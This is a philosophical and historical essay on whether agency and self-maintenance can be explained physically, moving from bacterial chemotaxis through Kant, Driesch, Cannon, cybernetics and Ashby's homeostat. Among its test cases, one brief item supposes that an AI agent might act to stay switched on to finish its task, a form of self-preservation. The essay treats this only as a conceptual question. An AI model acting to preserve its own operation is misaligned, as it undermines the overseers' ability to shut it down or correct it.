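# Whether agency and self-maintenance can be explained physically or computationally without presupposing a self

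## What it would mean to explain agency without assuming a self

Agency is the capacity of a system to act towards goals that are in some sense its own. People ordinarily attribute it to humans and other animals, and some philosophers of biology extend it to single cells. But Ball (2023) reports in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* that modern biology usually treats cells as sophisticated machines and leaves agency out. Much of what organisms do keeps them alive, so theories of agency tend also to be theories of self-maintenance, the activity by which a system maintains the conditions for its own existence. The dispute is over whether physical or computational processes can explain both agency and self-maintenance. Both definitions contain the word "own", so a sceptic will suspect that any explanation built on them already assumes a self that owns the goals.

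The standard simple example is the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swimming towards sugar. The cell has three or four helical filaments. While they all turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell along a fairly straight run. When some reverse, the bundle falls apart and the cell tumbles, then sets off in a new direction. *Reassessing the Standard Chemotaxis Framework for Understanding Biased Migration in Helicobacter pylori* describes what controls this switch. Receptors in the membrane bind molecules from outside and alter the activity of an enzyme, CheA, which controls how much of a second protein, CheY, carries a phosphate group. Phosphorylated CheY binds to the base of the filament's motor and makes a reversal more likely. When sugar becomes more plentiful, CheA becomes less active and the run lasts longer. As *Twists and turns* explains, the cell compares the current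 concentration with the concentration a few seconds ago. This requires a short memory, which a slower chemical adjustment provides.

Biophysicists can model in fine quantitative detail how a bacterium swims toward sugar, at least in simple gradients. It is less clear who, if anyone, wants the sugar. The signalling protein CheY surely doesn't. Perhaps the cell does, or perhaps the word "want" is useful only to the person observing it. The answer depends on what is meant by "who".

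### Senses of "self"

In the thinnest sense, a self is a bounded system, a physical or computational unit that an investigator can tell apart from its surroundings, such as a rock or a cell. Some systems also have a self-model, a representation of themselves that they use to control what they do, such as a robot's estimate of where its own arm is. "Self" can also mean a subject of experience, someone for whom things feel a certain way, or an agent-cause, a substance that causes actions and is not reducible to events or states within it. Descartes treated these last two as one. According to Barandiaran's (2025) summary in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Descartes held that the thinking self is conscious, indivisible, free and active, and takes up no space.

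A system can be a self in one sense without being one in another. *E. coli* is a bounded system, but its chemical memory lasts only a few seconds and records its surroundings, so calling it a self-model would be a stretch. The account of CheA and CheY also doesn't settle whether the cell feels anything.

A theory can therefore assume a self in the thinnest sense and still explain the other senses. Suppose it starts with a membrane and the chemistry inside, then explains how such a cell steers, how an animal's nervous system comes to represent the body it steers, and finally why some animals take themselves to be the cause of their own movements. The theory never assumes what it has yet to explain, because a membrane is not a small self-model or a small subject. It might still fail. None of these steps covers feeling, and a theory that never explained feeling would be incomplete, though not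 circular.

Even the thin sense requires a boundary between a system and its environment, which raises the question of who draws it. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) note that a table, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If a cell were an individual only in that way, its identity would depend on an observer. That observer is also an agent and would need another observer, and so on without end. The paper argues that a living cell avoids this regress by producing its own boundary, the membrane that separates it from everything else. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues instead that nearly every agent can be given many plausible boundaries and that choosing among them is a commitment the observer makes.

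The regress seems to follow only on a strong reading, where counting something as an individual is what makes it one. A surveyor who decides where a mountain ends does not create the mountain. So starting from a bounded system seems legitimate, provided that the boundary has physical effects and isn't just drawn by the theorist.

### Vicious circles and harmless loops

Saying that a picture forms in the brain and that something in the brain looks at it doesn't explain sight, because looking was the thing to explain. This is the homunculus regress, in which an agent is explained by an inner agent that then needs the same explanation. An explanation avoids the regress if the inner parts do simpler things than the whole does. The chemistry of *E. coli* clearly meets this condition. The bacterium can find sugar, while its protein CheY only picks up a phosphate group and binds to a motor that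 turns the flagella.

It is harder to notice when a theory assumes the agent whose goals it should explain. Barandiaran and colleagues collect definitions of agency from robotics and artificial intelligence, including Franklin and Graesser's, on which an agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", and Maes's, on which it "tries" to fulfil a set of goals. They object that nobody could use these definitions to find out whether a system is an agent, because the user must already know what counts as trying, or as the system's own agenda. Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, relay a similar objection to theories that base goals on feedback, the correction of a system's behaviour by its results. The objection is that these theories explain goal-directed behaviour by feedback mechanisms, and then explain feedback mechanisms as regulating for goal states.

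Circular definitions do not always ruin an explanation. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda gives the example of viscosity, which physicists define together with density and surface tension as properties of a whole fluid, not of single molecules. He thinks goals can be defined in the same way, together with an organism's repertoire of responses and its "affordances", the features of its surroundings that help or hinder it. That seems right as far as it goes, since interdefined terms can be justified by their use in predicting what organisms do. But they cannot show how goals arise from things that have none, and Fulda concedes that theories of this kind treat the organism's physical make-up as a black box.

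A cell that stops maintaining itself soon ceases to exist. Yet the word "itself" suggests that a complete cell exists first and then does the maintaining. If an explanation requires the maintaining to be done by a thing that exists before its own upkeep and apart from it, the explanation presupposes something that isn't there.

A running car engine shows how something can maintain itself without a self to do the maintaining. The engine turns the alternator, the alternator charges the battery, and the battery supplies the sparks that keep the engine turning. The engine keeps itself running without paradox, since each spark depends on earlier turning and a starter motor got the first turn going. An explanation is viciously circular if its first step assumes what it has to explain, and a causal loop spread out over time has no such step.

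Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, find a loop of this sort in a candle flame. The flame keeps the temperature above the threshold for combustion, vaporises the wax, and sets up air currents that bring in oxygen and carry off the waste. Those conditions sustain the reactions, and the reactions make the flame. (Later work refines the idea into closure of constraints, an arrangement in which the structures that channel a system's processes depend on one another for their upkeep.)

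An engine still exists after someone switches it off, but a flame no longer exists once it is put out. Christensen and Bickhard draw the same distinction between a rock and a cell. A rock holds together long after the magma has cooled, and splitting it produces two smaller rocks. A cell must keep doing work to hold together, and if it is split at an arbitrary point, it usually collapses into its chemical constituents. Saying that a cell maintains "itself" doesn't presuppose a self, because the word refers to a process whose earlier stages bring about its later ones. But this doesn't yet give us any reason to speak of goals.

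### Purposes, norms and five test cases

Teleology is the explanation of a thing or process by the end it serves, or the end-directedness that such an explanation describes. According to Fulda, saying that a system does A in order to achieve G commits us to two further claims, other things being equal. The system would have done something else if G had required it, and if it had had a different goal, it would have done whatever that goal required. For example, a cheetah that runs left after a gazelle would have run right if the gazelle had gone right.

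A purpose is intrinsic if it belongs to the system itself and extrinsic if a designer or user gives it. A norm is a standard by which a system's activity counts as success or failure. Norms distinguish a bacterium from a planet. Barandiaran and Egbert (2014) observe in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* that one might describe a bacterium as failing to climb a sugar gradient, but it makes little sense to say that a planet has failed to follow its orbit. Norms also distinguish actions from other bodily movements. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from that person's own muscles and nerves, but Barandiaran and colleagues do not count them as actions, because they neither succeed nor fail by any norm of the person's.

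A system self-replicates when it produces another system of the same kind, including whatever lets the copy replicate in turn. Self-replication is easy to confuse with self-maintenance, but a mule maintains itself for decades and almost never has offspring.

Five cases put the theories under strain in different places:

- A thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold a room near a set temperature. The householder chooses the temperature.
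- A candle flame keeps up the heat, fuel vapour and air supply on which it burns. It has no distinct parts that make distinct contributions to this, which is why Mossio and colleagues deny that anything in a flame has a function.
- A bacterium rebuilds its own membrane and proteins, and swims towards the food that pays for the rebuilding.
- A self-copying program is code that, when a computer runs it, produces another copy able to do the same. The computer, and the people who look after it, supply the energy and the repairs.
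- An AI agent is a program, nowadays usually with a large language model at its core, that works through a task in many steps and uses software tools on the way. Its user sets the task, but staying switched on may help to finish it, so the question of self-preservation arises: behaviour that protects a system's continued existence or operation, whether as an end or as a means.

How many of these are agents depends heavily on the definition. Russell and Norvig's textbook definition, which Barandiaran and colleagues cite, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes the thermostat. *Active Inference* (2026), which examines what agency would mean for AI systems, requires that actions rest on mental states such as beliefs and desires, follow rationally from them, and be causally explained by them. This much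 stricter standard probably excludes the bacterium.

### What a good account has to deliver

A good account of agency must first give a mechanism. In Fulda's strict version of this requirement, the theory must state the physical conditions that make something an agent in terms that do not mention agents. Giving a mechanism is easy by itself, since thermostats and planets also have mechanisms.

The account must also explain why the goal belongs to the system rather than to its builder or an observer. A thermostat does not meet this requirement. Mossio and colleagues argue that living things do, because the goal states of a self-maintaining system are the stable states in which it can go on existing, so its existence depends on what it does. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, doubts that theories of this kind make goals and norms independent of an observer. The same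 reasoning also has the awkward consequence of giving a candle flame a goal. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the account, according to Nahas and Sachs in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*. A biologist can work with a model of goal-directedness that includes flames, but someone who wants to know what a goal is will need either a principled way to exclude them or a willingness to accept that they have goals.

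An explanation of agency must also allow for failure. If the norm is simply to go on existing, a flame that goes out has failed, but an animal that lunges at an insect and misses has plainly failed at something too, even though it survives. Fulda raises this objection to theories that identify goals with self-maintenance, because they seem to make failure all or nothing. Allowing for failure is in tension with the demand for a mechanism, because a mechanism determines what does happen, while failure requires a standard that what happens can fall short of. The theory has to find that standard in the system without relying on an outside judge.

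Fulda would add a stricter requirement, that talk of goals must explain something the mechanism leaves out. He argues that a chemical description of a swimming bacterium explains how a particular run came about, but leaves out that the cell would have used another response had conditions been different. This is less clear than he suggests. Models of chemotaxis also make predictions for gradients nobody has tried yet, so the chemistry does cover many of these counterfactuals. It does not include any notion of the cell getting things right, but that is already part of the demand for norms, and Fulda's extra requirement may add little to it. Fulda himself allows that his opponents could decline to meet the extra requirement.

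### Where the answers divide

Some accounts hold that goals are real and that physics and chemistry can explain them. Barandiaran and colleagues, Mossio and colleagues, and Christensen and Bickhard all derive an organism's goals from how it maintains itself. They start with reactions far from equilibrium, not with a subject, and try to explain how an individual with norms arises. Barandiaran has since gone further and claims that such systems ground a form of causation peculiar to agents, in which actions replace events and norms replace laws. If this works, something like an agent-cause can be explained without being assumed at the start.

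On a more relaxed view, goals are a useful way of describing certain systems. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Ball gives the example of a cannonball and a pigeon dropped from a tower. Newton's laws are enough to predict what the cannonball will do, but to predict much about the pigeon, it helps to suppose that it wants to avoid hitting the ground. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes a related claim, that whether a system is an agent at all depends on the observer's choices. Something that depends on a frame can still be real, though, as a train's speed is.

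The obvious problem with this view is that describing is something agents do. If the bacterium has goals only for an observer, the observer's own goals seem to need an observer too. A defender can reply that observers can describe one another or themselves in the same way, and that no privileged describer has to come first. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that Dennett's stance leaves unexplained how an action starts. The paper favours theories in which the agent determines its own actions, because they are at least attempts to explain this.

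Others hold that goals require a subject. Ball notes that some writers speak of agency only where there is deliberate intention, perhaps even consciousness. He disagrees, siding with Aristotle, who thought it absurd to deny a purpose merely because nobody sees the agent deliberate. Requiring a subject has the advantage of modelling agency on the clearest case, a person acting on purpose. But Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency* that it is hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds of agency with theories that begin with human intentional action. If these writers are right that goals require a subject, there is no subject that wants the sugar, and the similarity between a bacterium's search for food and a person's needs some other explanation.

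## Kant on organisms and the vitalist answer (1790–1930s)

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant traced the apparent design of organisms to the way people think. He argued that people can make sense of how an organism's parts fit together only by imagining that somebody planned them, which doesn't settle whether anybody did.

### The tree and the watch

Kant imagines a traveller who finds a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of a seemingly uninhabited country. Wind, waves and animals are so unlikely to have made it that the traveller will conclude it was drawn by someone who had the idea of a hexagon. The hexagon's purpose is extrinsic, because it came from whoever drew it. Usefulness alone doesn't show that a thing has even an extrinsic purpose. Pines thrive on the sand that the sea left behind in northern Europe, but Kant saw no reason to think that the sea left it there for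 the pines.

A tree is a product of nature, so any purpose it has as a tree must be intrinsic. In section 64 Kant provisionally proposed that a thing is a "natural purpose" if it is "both cause and effect of itself", and he described three ways in which this is true of a tree. It produces other trees of its species, so the species keeps producing itself. It also produces itself as an individual when it grows, because it converts raw matter into its own kind of material and builds itself from that. Finally, its parts sustain one another. The tree produces the leaves, but the leaves also sustain the tree, and repeatedly stripping them off kills it.

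Kant found his own phrase inexact, and in section 65 he replaced it with two conditions. The parts of a natural purpose must be possible only through their relation to the whole, both in existing at all and in having the form they do. They must also produce one another, so that each is cause and effect of the others' form. (Neither condition mentions offspring, so a mule qualifies.)

A watch meets the first condition, since its wheels got their shapes and positions from a watchmaker's idea of the whole watch. But it doesn't meet the second, because one wheel moves another without making it, and a watch that loses a wheel doesn't grow a new one. A self-sustaining car engine also fails the second condition, since its alternator charges the battery but didn't build it.

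### Why Kant denied that anyone could know this

The first condition is difficult because causes come before their effects, and it is hard to see how a whole that doesn't exist yet could determine its parts. With artefacts, someone has an idea of the whole beforehand. In Kant's example, a house brings in rent, and the rent is also, in a sense, the reason the house exists, but only because the owner thought of it before building.

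Kreines (2008), in *The Logic of Life*, uses a tiger's claws to illustrate the problem of explaining organisms. The claws help the tiger only after they have grown, so that help can't have made them grow. A plan made in advance would avoid this problem. But Kant held that matter has no intentions, so the tiger's parts can't have planned anything, and an outside planner would make the tiger an artefact. It therefore seems that a material thing can't both organise itself and have parts that exist for the sake of the whole.

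Kant considered and rejected the idea that a soul inside the organism plans its organisation. If the soul works through matter that is already organised, that organisation remains unexplained. If the soul builds the body, the explanation again relies on a craftsman, and the body is no longer a product of nature.

Kant said explicitly that his argument does not show that organisms can't arise mechanically. In his view, humans explain a whole by its parts, so we can conceive of a whole shaping its parts only by supposing that someone's representation of the whole guided their formation. In section 77 he allowed that a higher kind of mind might find a mechanical basis for organisms.

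Kant reconciled two maxims that seem to conflict by treating both as regulative, meaning rules for conducting an investigation. The first is that we must judge all material things to be possible by merely mechanical laws. The second is that we cannot judge some of them this way and need final causes, or purposes. If these were constitutive principles, meaning claims about how things come about, one of them would have to be false. As a rule for investigation, the second maxim leads an anatomist who assumes that nothing in an animal is in vain to ask what an unfamiliar gland is for, and the anatomist can then look for the mechanism. The assumption is useful even if nobody can know that the gland has a purpose.

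Kant doubted that the search for mechanical explanations would get far. In section 75 he called it absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain even a blade of grass by natural laws that no intention had ordered.

The subject that Kant's account needs is the biologist studying the organism. We know from our own case what it is to act for a purpose, and we judge organisms by a distant analogy with it. The organism itself only has to be a bounded system, and Kant doesn't try to derive a richer self from it.

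Gambarotto and Nahas (2022), in *Teleology and the Organism*, trace his denial partly to a definition he inherited. Christian Wolff, the philosopher who coined the word "teleology", had treated purposes as intentions, ultimately God's. Kant kept the definition but wouldn't let science appeal to God, which left purposes with no place except in the observer's way of thinking. That seems right, but the definition can't be the whole story. As Kreines argues, calling teleology a different kind of explanation does not help unless the later benefit can somehow influence the earlier growth. (Later theorists have looked for Kant's circle in nature, despite Teufel's objection, relayed by Cuciniello (2026) in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, that a whole whose parts have changed is no longer the same whole.)

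### Hegel's reply

Hegel praised Kant's idea of inner purpose and denied that such purpose requires an idea in anyone's mind. In his *Science of Logic* (1812–1816), he gives a living thing three features: its organs are means and ends for one another, it takes in material from its surroundings, and it reproduces its kind.

On Kreines's reconstruction of Hegel, reproduction explains how a tiger can have claws because of what claws do for tigers. An individual tiger's claws did not cause themselves, but claws helped its ancestors survive long enough to breed. The structure that existed before the tiger was that of its species, which Hegel called the tiger's "concept", although nobody has to think it. He also considered the purpose inner, because the species is the tiger's own nature.

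A Kantian can ask whether the first organism had purposes. Kreines considers a heap of matter that arranges itself into a working cell by an incredible coincidence, perhaps when lightning strikes it. The cell's parts are not there because of anything earlier parts of that kind did, so the cell has no purposes. A Hegelian can accept this and reply that the cell's descendants do have purposes, because their parts are there as a result of what parts of that kind did for the first cell.

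The reply is consistent but has an odd result. The first cell and its daughter could be chemically identical and swim towards the same sugar, yet only the daughter would have parts that serve a purpose. Hegel's account explains why an organism has the organs it has better than it explains what makes a goal the organism's own now. It also leaves open how matter first came to life, which Kreines thinks is a separate question from Kant's question about purposes.

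### Driesch's sea urchins

A century after Kant, the German embryologist Hans Driesch came to believe he had experimental proof that no mechanism could produce an organism. He had begun by testing August Weismann's theory that the nucleus of an egg contains a complicated structure corresponding to the parts of the adult, and that cell divisions distribute its pieces among the new cells. The first division, for instance, might separate left from right. Wilhelm Roux seemed to confirm this in 1888, when he killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle and the other cell grew into half an embryo.

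Three years later Driesch tried something similar with sea urchins, whose eggs survive rough handling. In his lectures, *The Foundations of the Physiology of Development*, he describes shaking two-cell embryos hard enough to kill one cell or separate the two. At first a surviving cell divided as though its neighbour were still there, forming a half-ball of eight cells when a normal embryo would have had sixteen. By the evening it had about two hundred cells and its edge was bending inwards, and by the next morning it was a complete hollow ball, swimming. Driesch still expected only half a gut to form, but the embryo became a whole larva, smaller than usual and otherwise typical.

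A single cell from a four-cell embryo also produced a whole larva. When Driesch pressed eggs between glass plates, he changed which nuclei lay next to each other, but normal larvae still developed. He even raised one giant organism by fusing two embryos. These results refuted Weismann's theory, at least for the early divisions of the sea urchin.

Driesch then argued, much more ambitiously, that no machine could explain the embryo's development. By a machine he meant any arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a typical effect, and he assumed that a machine for building a three-dimensional body must have different parts in different places. Any sufficiently large piece of the early embryo can produce a whole larva, so each such piece must contain the whole machine. But these pieces can overlap and vary in size, so material that serves as one part of the machine in one piece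 must serve as a different part in another. When all the possible pieces are considered, every bit of material must be able to serve as every part, which Driesch thought was impossible for a machine.

Driesch concluded by elimination that something other than physics and chemistry directs development. He called it entelechy, Aristotle's word for something that bears its end in itself. He held that it has no parts in space, yet somehow contains the complexity of the finished body. It adds no energy to the embryo, in his account, and works by suspending some of the reactions that could occur there and releasing others. Entelechy is very like an agent-cause, because it intervenes in events in the embryo for the sake of a result and is not reducible to those events.

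### What was wrong with entelechy

Kant's objection to the soul applies to entelechy too. If the embryo becomes a whole larva because something in it already has that larva as its goal, we still don't know how this thing came to have the goal, or how it gets matter into the right shape.

Rudolf Carnap and other philosophers of science objected that entelechy yields no predictions. Driesch replied that every science has to introduce something new and elementary when its existing concepts can't explain the facts. Physicists did this with magnetism, but they also found laws for calculating how strongly a magnet will pull, and Driesch had no such laws for entelechy.

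Driesch's own lectures include cases that he explained without entelechy. Separated cells of comb jellies, sea animals somewhat like jellyfish, develop into half-larvae. In frogs, T. H. Morgan killed one of the first two cells, as Roux had, and found that the survivor formed half an embryo if he left it alone but could form a whole one if he turned the egg over. Driesch explained these differences by the structure of the protoplasm, the material of the cell, and by whether it could rearrange itself. So predicting whether a fragment will become a half or a whole requires examining the protoplasm, and adding an entelechy doesn't improve the prediction.

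According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, Jesse Francis McClendon reproduced Driesch's result in frogs in 1910. The result suggests that Roux got half-embryos because he killed one cell, not because of a difference between frogs and sea urchins.

Later embryologists explained the recovery by signals between cells. In the 1930s Sven Hörstadius grafted the small cells at the bottom of one sea-urchin embryo onto the top of another. Cells there that would normally have formed outer skin formed a second gut instead. Biologists have since identified many of the molecules involved, including Nodal, a protein that marks the side where the mouth will form. Nodal stimulates production of both itself and an inhibitor, Lefty, which spreads further and confines Nodal production to that side. This signaling begins well after the two-cell stage, so an embryo grown from one separated cell can set up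 the same pattern across fewer cells.

Driesch had considered diffusion between cells and rejected it because he could remove one of the first four cells and still get a normal larva. That is a good argument against a system that needs every cell in its assigned place, but not against one in which each cell has the same equipment and responds to whatever neighbours it has. The cells of an early embryo carry the same genome, so in this respect the embryo is the kind of machine Driesch ridiculed, one that is "the same in all its parts".

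He also overestimated how interchangeable the pieces are. When Hörstadius cut embryos across the middle, the top halves usually became hollow balls with no gut.

### Bernard and Cannon on the steady body

Signals between cells explain how a fragment becomes a whole larva, but not why a whole larva counts as a success and a half-larva as a failure. Physiology made similar progress with adult bodies and left a similar question unanswered.

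The French physiologist Claude Bernard pointed out that most of an animal's cells live in its blood and other fluids rather than in the surrounding air or water. He called these fluids the inner environment. He had discovered that the liver makes sugar and releases it into the blood, even when the animal has eaten none. In lectures published in 1878, he argued that a constant inner environment allows an animal to live freely in changing surroundings. Bernard insisted that physical and chemical conditions determine every process in the body. Yet he also wrote of a "directing idea" in an organism's development, so Kant's problem partly remained.

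The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in 1926 for the body's steady states, and described the processes that maintain them in *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932). When blood sugar falls too low, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, and the liver responds by releasing sugar. When blood sugar rises, the pancreas releases insulin, and the tissues take up sugar and store it. Cannon also removed the sympathetic nerves of cats, which act on the blood vessels, the adrenal glands and other organs. The cats survived in the shelter of the laboratory but were much worse at keeping warm in the cold.

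Homeostasis is a mechanism for self-maintenance, and it assumes no self beyond a bounded system. But it doesn't explain why the steady value is the organism's own goal. A physiologist can identify the target as the value to which the body returns after a disturbance, or as the value that keeps the animal alive, and these can differ. In people with chronic high blood pressure, the reflexes that steady the pressure from moment to moment reset to defend the higher level, even though that level damages the arteries. If the target is whatever value the body returns to, this isn't a malfunction. To call it one, we need another standard, and survival is the obvious candidate. Cannon took that standard for granted, but homeostasis by itself doesn't explain why it should be a standard for the patient's body and not just for the doctor.

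## Goals as feedback: cybernetics and its critics (1943–1953)

During the Second World War, engineers built guns and torpedoes that corrected their own aim. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, who had worked with Cannon, thought that these weapons were similar in some way to living bodies. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed that purposive behaviour, in its most interesting form, responds to the gap between the present state and a goal. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in a 1948 book.

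### Purpose as the correction of error

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) considers only an object's output, meaning the changes it makes in its surroundings, and its input, meaning the outside events that change it. It ignores whatever is inside the object. The paper counts any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour, which it then sorts by a series of divisions. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone or a soaring bird. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this definition of purposeful behaviour, but a clock doesn't, even though somebody designed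 it for a purpose, because its hands aren't heading for any final position.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" next divides purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nothing it sees after starting can alter the movement. The torpedo keeps receiving signals from the ship and steers to reduce the remaining error. This is negative feedback, and the paper reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that uses it. The paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may need negative feedback, which is hard to reconcile with the snake example. Feedback can also be predictive. An amoeba only follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs towards where the mouse will be.

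This removes one of the obstacles that troubled Kant, that a later event can't cause an earlier one. The torpedo's collision with the ship is in the future and may never happen, but the rudder responds to the present angle between the torpedo's heading and the ship. Rosenblueth and his co-authors thought that teleology had fallen into disrepute mainly because people took it to require causes that come after their effects. They thought scientists could give up such causes and keep purpose.

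Feedback also explains one kind of failure. A machine that corrects itself too strongly overshoots in one direction and then the other, swinging more and more widely until it misses its target. Something similar happens when people with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, try to drink a glass of water. The hand is steady at rest, but it oscillates more and more as the glass approaches the mouth, and the water spills. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggested that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement. The only evidence was this resemblance, but physiologists could test the hypothesis, and the idea of entelechy had never led to one they could test.

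The example also includes somebody who has decided to drink. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that when we lift a glass, we select a purpose, not a set of muscle contractions, and the movement follows automatically. Feedback explains how the movement follows but not how the purpose is selected. If something inside the person selects it by wanting a drink, the homunculus regress begins. A cyberneticist could answer that thirst belongs to a larger feedback loop, which regulates the water in the blood, but then we need to know where that loop gets its target.

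### A thermostat in numbers

A heated room shows how much feedback can explain and where the explanation stops. Suppose it is 0 degrees outside and the householder sets the thermostat to 20. For every degree by which the room is warmer than the air outside, it loses 0.1 degrees an hour. For every degree by which the room is below 20, the heater warms it by 0.4 degrees an hour. If T is the temperature of the room, then

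change in T per hour = 0.4 × (20 − T) − 0.1 × (T − 0).

At 0 degrees the heater adds 8 degrees an hour and the room loses nothing. At 10 degrees the heater adds 4 and the room loses 1. Warming stops at 16 degrees, where the heater adds 1.6 degrees an hour and the room loses 1.6. A room that starts at 0 reaches about 10 degrees in two hours and about 15 in six.

The room stays 4 degrees short of the target because this heater runs only while there is an error. At 20 degrees it would be off, and the room would cool. A heater that responded more strongly, adding 1.9 degrees an hour for each degree of error, would hold the room at 19. Engineers can eliminate the gap by making the heater respond to how long an error has lasted as well as to its size.

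Now suppose the temperature outside falls to −10. With the thermostat, the room settles at 14, only 2 degrees lower than before. A heater with a fixed output of 1.6 degrees an hour would also have held the room at 16 on the milder day, but would now let it fall to 6. If the householder then turns the thermostat down to 15, the room settles at 10. The thermostat's heating changes with both the weather and the target, so it roughly meets both of Fulda's conditions for doing A in order to achieve G.

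Feedback doesn't explain why a thermostat is set to 20°C. The thermostat would work equally well at 5°C. The householder chose 20°C because people are comfortable at about that temperature, so the purpose is extrinsic to the thermostat. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call a homing torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because seeking a target is part of how it works, whereas one can fire a gun at nothing in particular. It doesn't follow that the torpedo has a goal of its own.

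The same equation can describe a room with no thermostat. A room without a heater might share a thin wall with a flat that the neighbours keep at 20 degrees. If heat through the wall warms the room by 0.4 degrees an hour for each degree of difference between them, the equation is unchanged. The room warms along the same curve and stops at 16, but nobody would call 20 degrees its goal. The 1943 classification can separate the two cases because the second room is passive. Its heat comes directly from next door, while the thermostat's signal only controls a boiler with its own fuel. This is a physical difference, but it isn't obvious why the source of the energy should determine whether something has a goal.

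### Ashby's homeostat

A thermostat can't regulate temperature until someone has wired it correctly. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how a brain, if it is a machine, comes to be wired correctly without anyone wiring it. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may sniff at it, stalk it or walk into it, whereas a grown cat sits at a comfortable distance and moves back when the fire burns hotter.

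Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) defined this improvement in terms of "essential variables", the quantities that must stay within limits for an animal to live. A man's systolic blood pressure is an essential variable because a fall from 120 to 30 soon kills him, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one makes no difference to his survival. Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. He saw this as extending Cannon's homeostasis from inherited reflexes to learned behaviour.

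Ashby built the homeostat to show that a machine could adapt in this sense. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet is from its central position, the more current its unit sends to the other three units, and this current pushes their magnets one way or the other. A movement in any unit therefore disturbs the rest, and they act back on it. Depending on how the units are connected, the magnets either return to the centre after a nudge or swing away from it faster and faster.

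When a magnet swings more than about 45 degrees from the centre, it closes a relay, and a rotary switch moves to its next position, changing the direction and strength of a connection into the magnet's unit. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, which gives 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. If the magnet stays beyond the limit, the switch moves again. Once the magnets are back within their limits, the relays open and the switches stay where they are.

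In one demonstration Ashby let a single unit act on itself and then reversed its connection by hand. The magnet became unstable, three new settings failed to stabilize it, and the fourth succeeded. In another he joined two magnets with a glass fibre so they had to move together, a complication he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. The switches changed the settings until the joined magnets were stable. When he removed the fibre, the magnets became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

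When an arrangement of the homeostat's connections is unstable, it pushes a magnet past its limit, which triggers a new arrangement. A stable arrangement lasts because it never triggers its own replacement, and no part of the homeostat compares arrangements or recognises a stable one. The relay only closes at a certain angle, which is much simpler than adapting, so the explanation does not rely on a homunculus. Ashby contrasted the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected to the ailerons backwards, which would make a roll worse until the aircraft crashed. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but would then keep changing its connections until the aircraft levelled. It would have to do so in time, and Ashby accepted that in an animal the trigger for a change must come well before the lethal limit.

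Random search also gets slow as systems grow. If each part has an even chance of being right and all the parts must be right at once, four parts succeed about once in 16 attempts, and a hundred parts about once in 10³⁰. Ashby conceded that his principle was inadequate for large systems where every part affects every other. In the later chapters he supposed that many parts of a brain stay constant for long stretches, so that smaller groups can settle separately.

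Ashby's first example from nature was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. The zoologist H. S. Jennings surrounded it with grains of carmine, a red dye. *Stentor* bent to one side, then briefly reversed the beating of its cilia to drive the grains off, then contracted into its tube. If the grains kept coming, it broke loose and swam away. Jennings noted that such animals go from one response to another until something relieves the irritation, and Ashby thought he could explain why in physical terms. The comparison fits the way the search ends, but *Stentor* usually tries its responses in the same order, which looks more like an inherited list than random rewiring.

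The homeostat finds its own stable arrangement, but Ashby decided what it should avoid. A magnet at 50 degrees does the machine no harm. If Ashby had wired the relays to close when a magnet was within 45 degrees of the centre, the switches would have been just as effective at discarding arrangements that brought the magnets to the centre and keeping those that drove them to the edge.

Nobody sets an animal's limits, so Ashby proposed finding them by experiment. A biologist would push each variable away from its usual value and see whether the disturbance dies down or grows until the animal has turned into something very different. If a rat's pulse drops to zero, its breathing soon stops, its body cools to room temperature, and bacteria multiply in its tissues. This test improves on homeostasis alone, which doesn't explain what is wrong with a body that keeps its blood pressure dangerously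 high. On Ashby's account, that pressure will eventually drive other variables past the point of recovery. But he started from the premise that a biologist must regard the brain as a means to survival, and his experiments would not explain why dying should count as failure.

### Taylor's objections

The American philosopher Richard Taylor doubted that cybernetics had identified purpose at all. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he argued that the 1943 definitions were much too broad. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a perfectly still object is behaving whenever other things move around it. The definitions also describe a goal as a final "correlation" with another object or event, but they don't explain the term, which ordinarily covers any mutual relationship. Almost any process that comes to an end then seems to have a goal. For example,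 a firework rocket that burns its own fuel and lands on a particular roof ends in a definite relation to another object.

If we rule out the roof as the rocket's goal because nobody would interpret it that way, then the interpreter is determining the goal. Taylor suspected that people can't identify the goal of an inanimate process without unknowingly bringing in human purposes.

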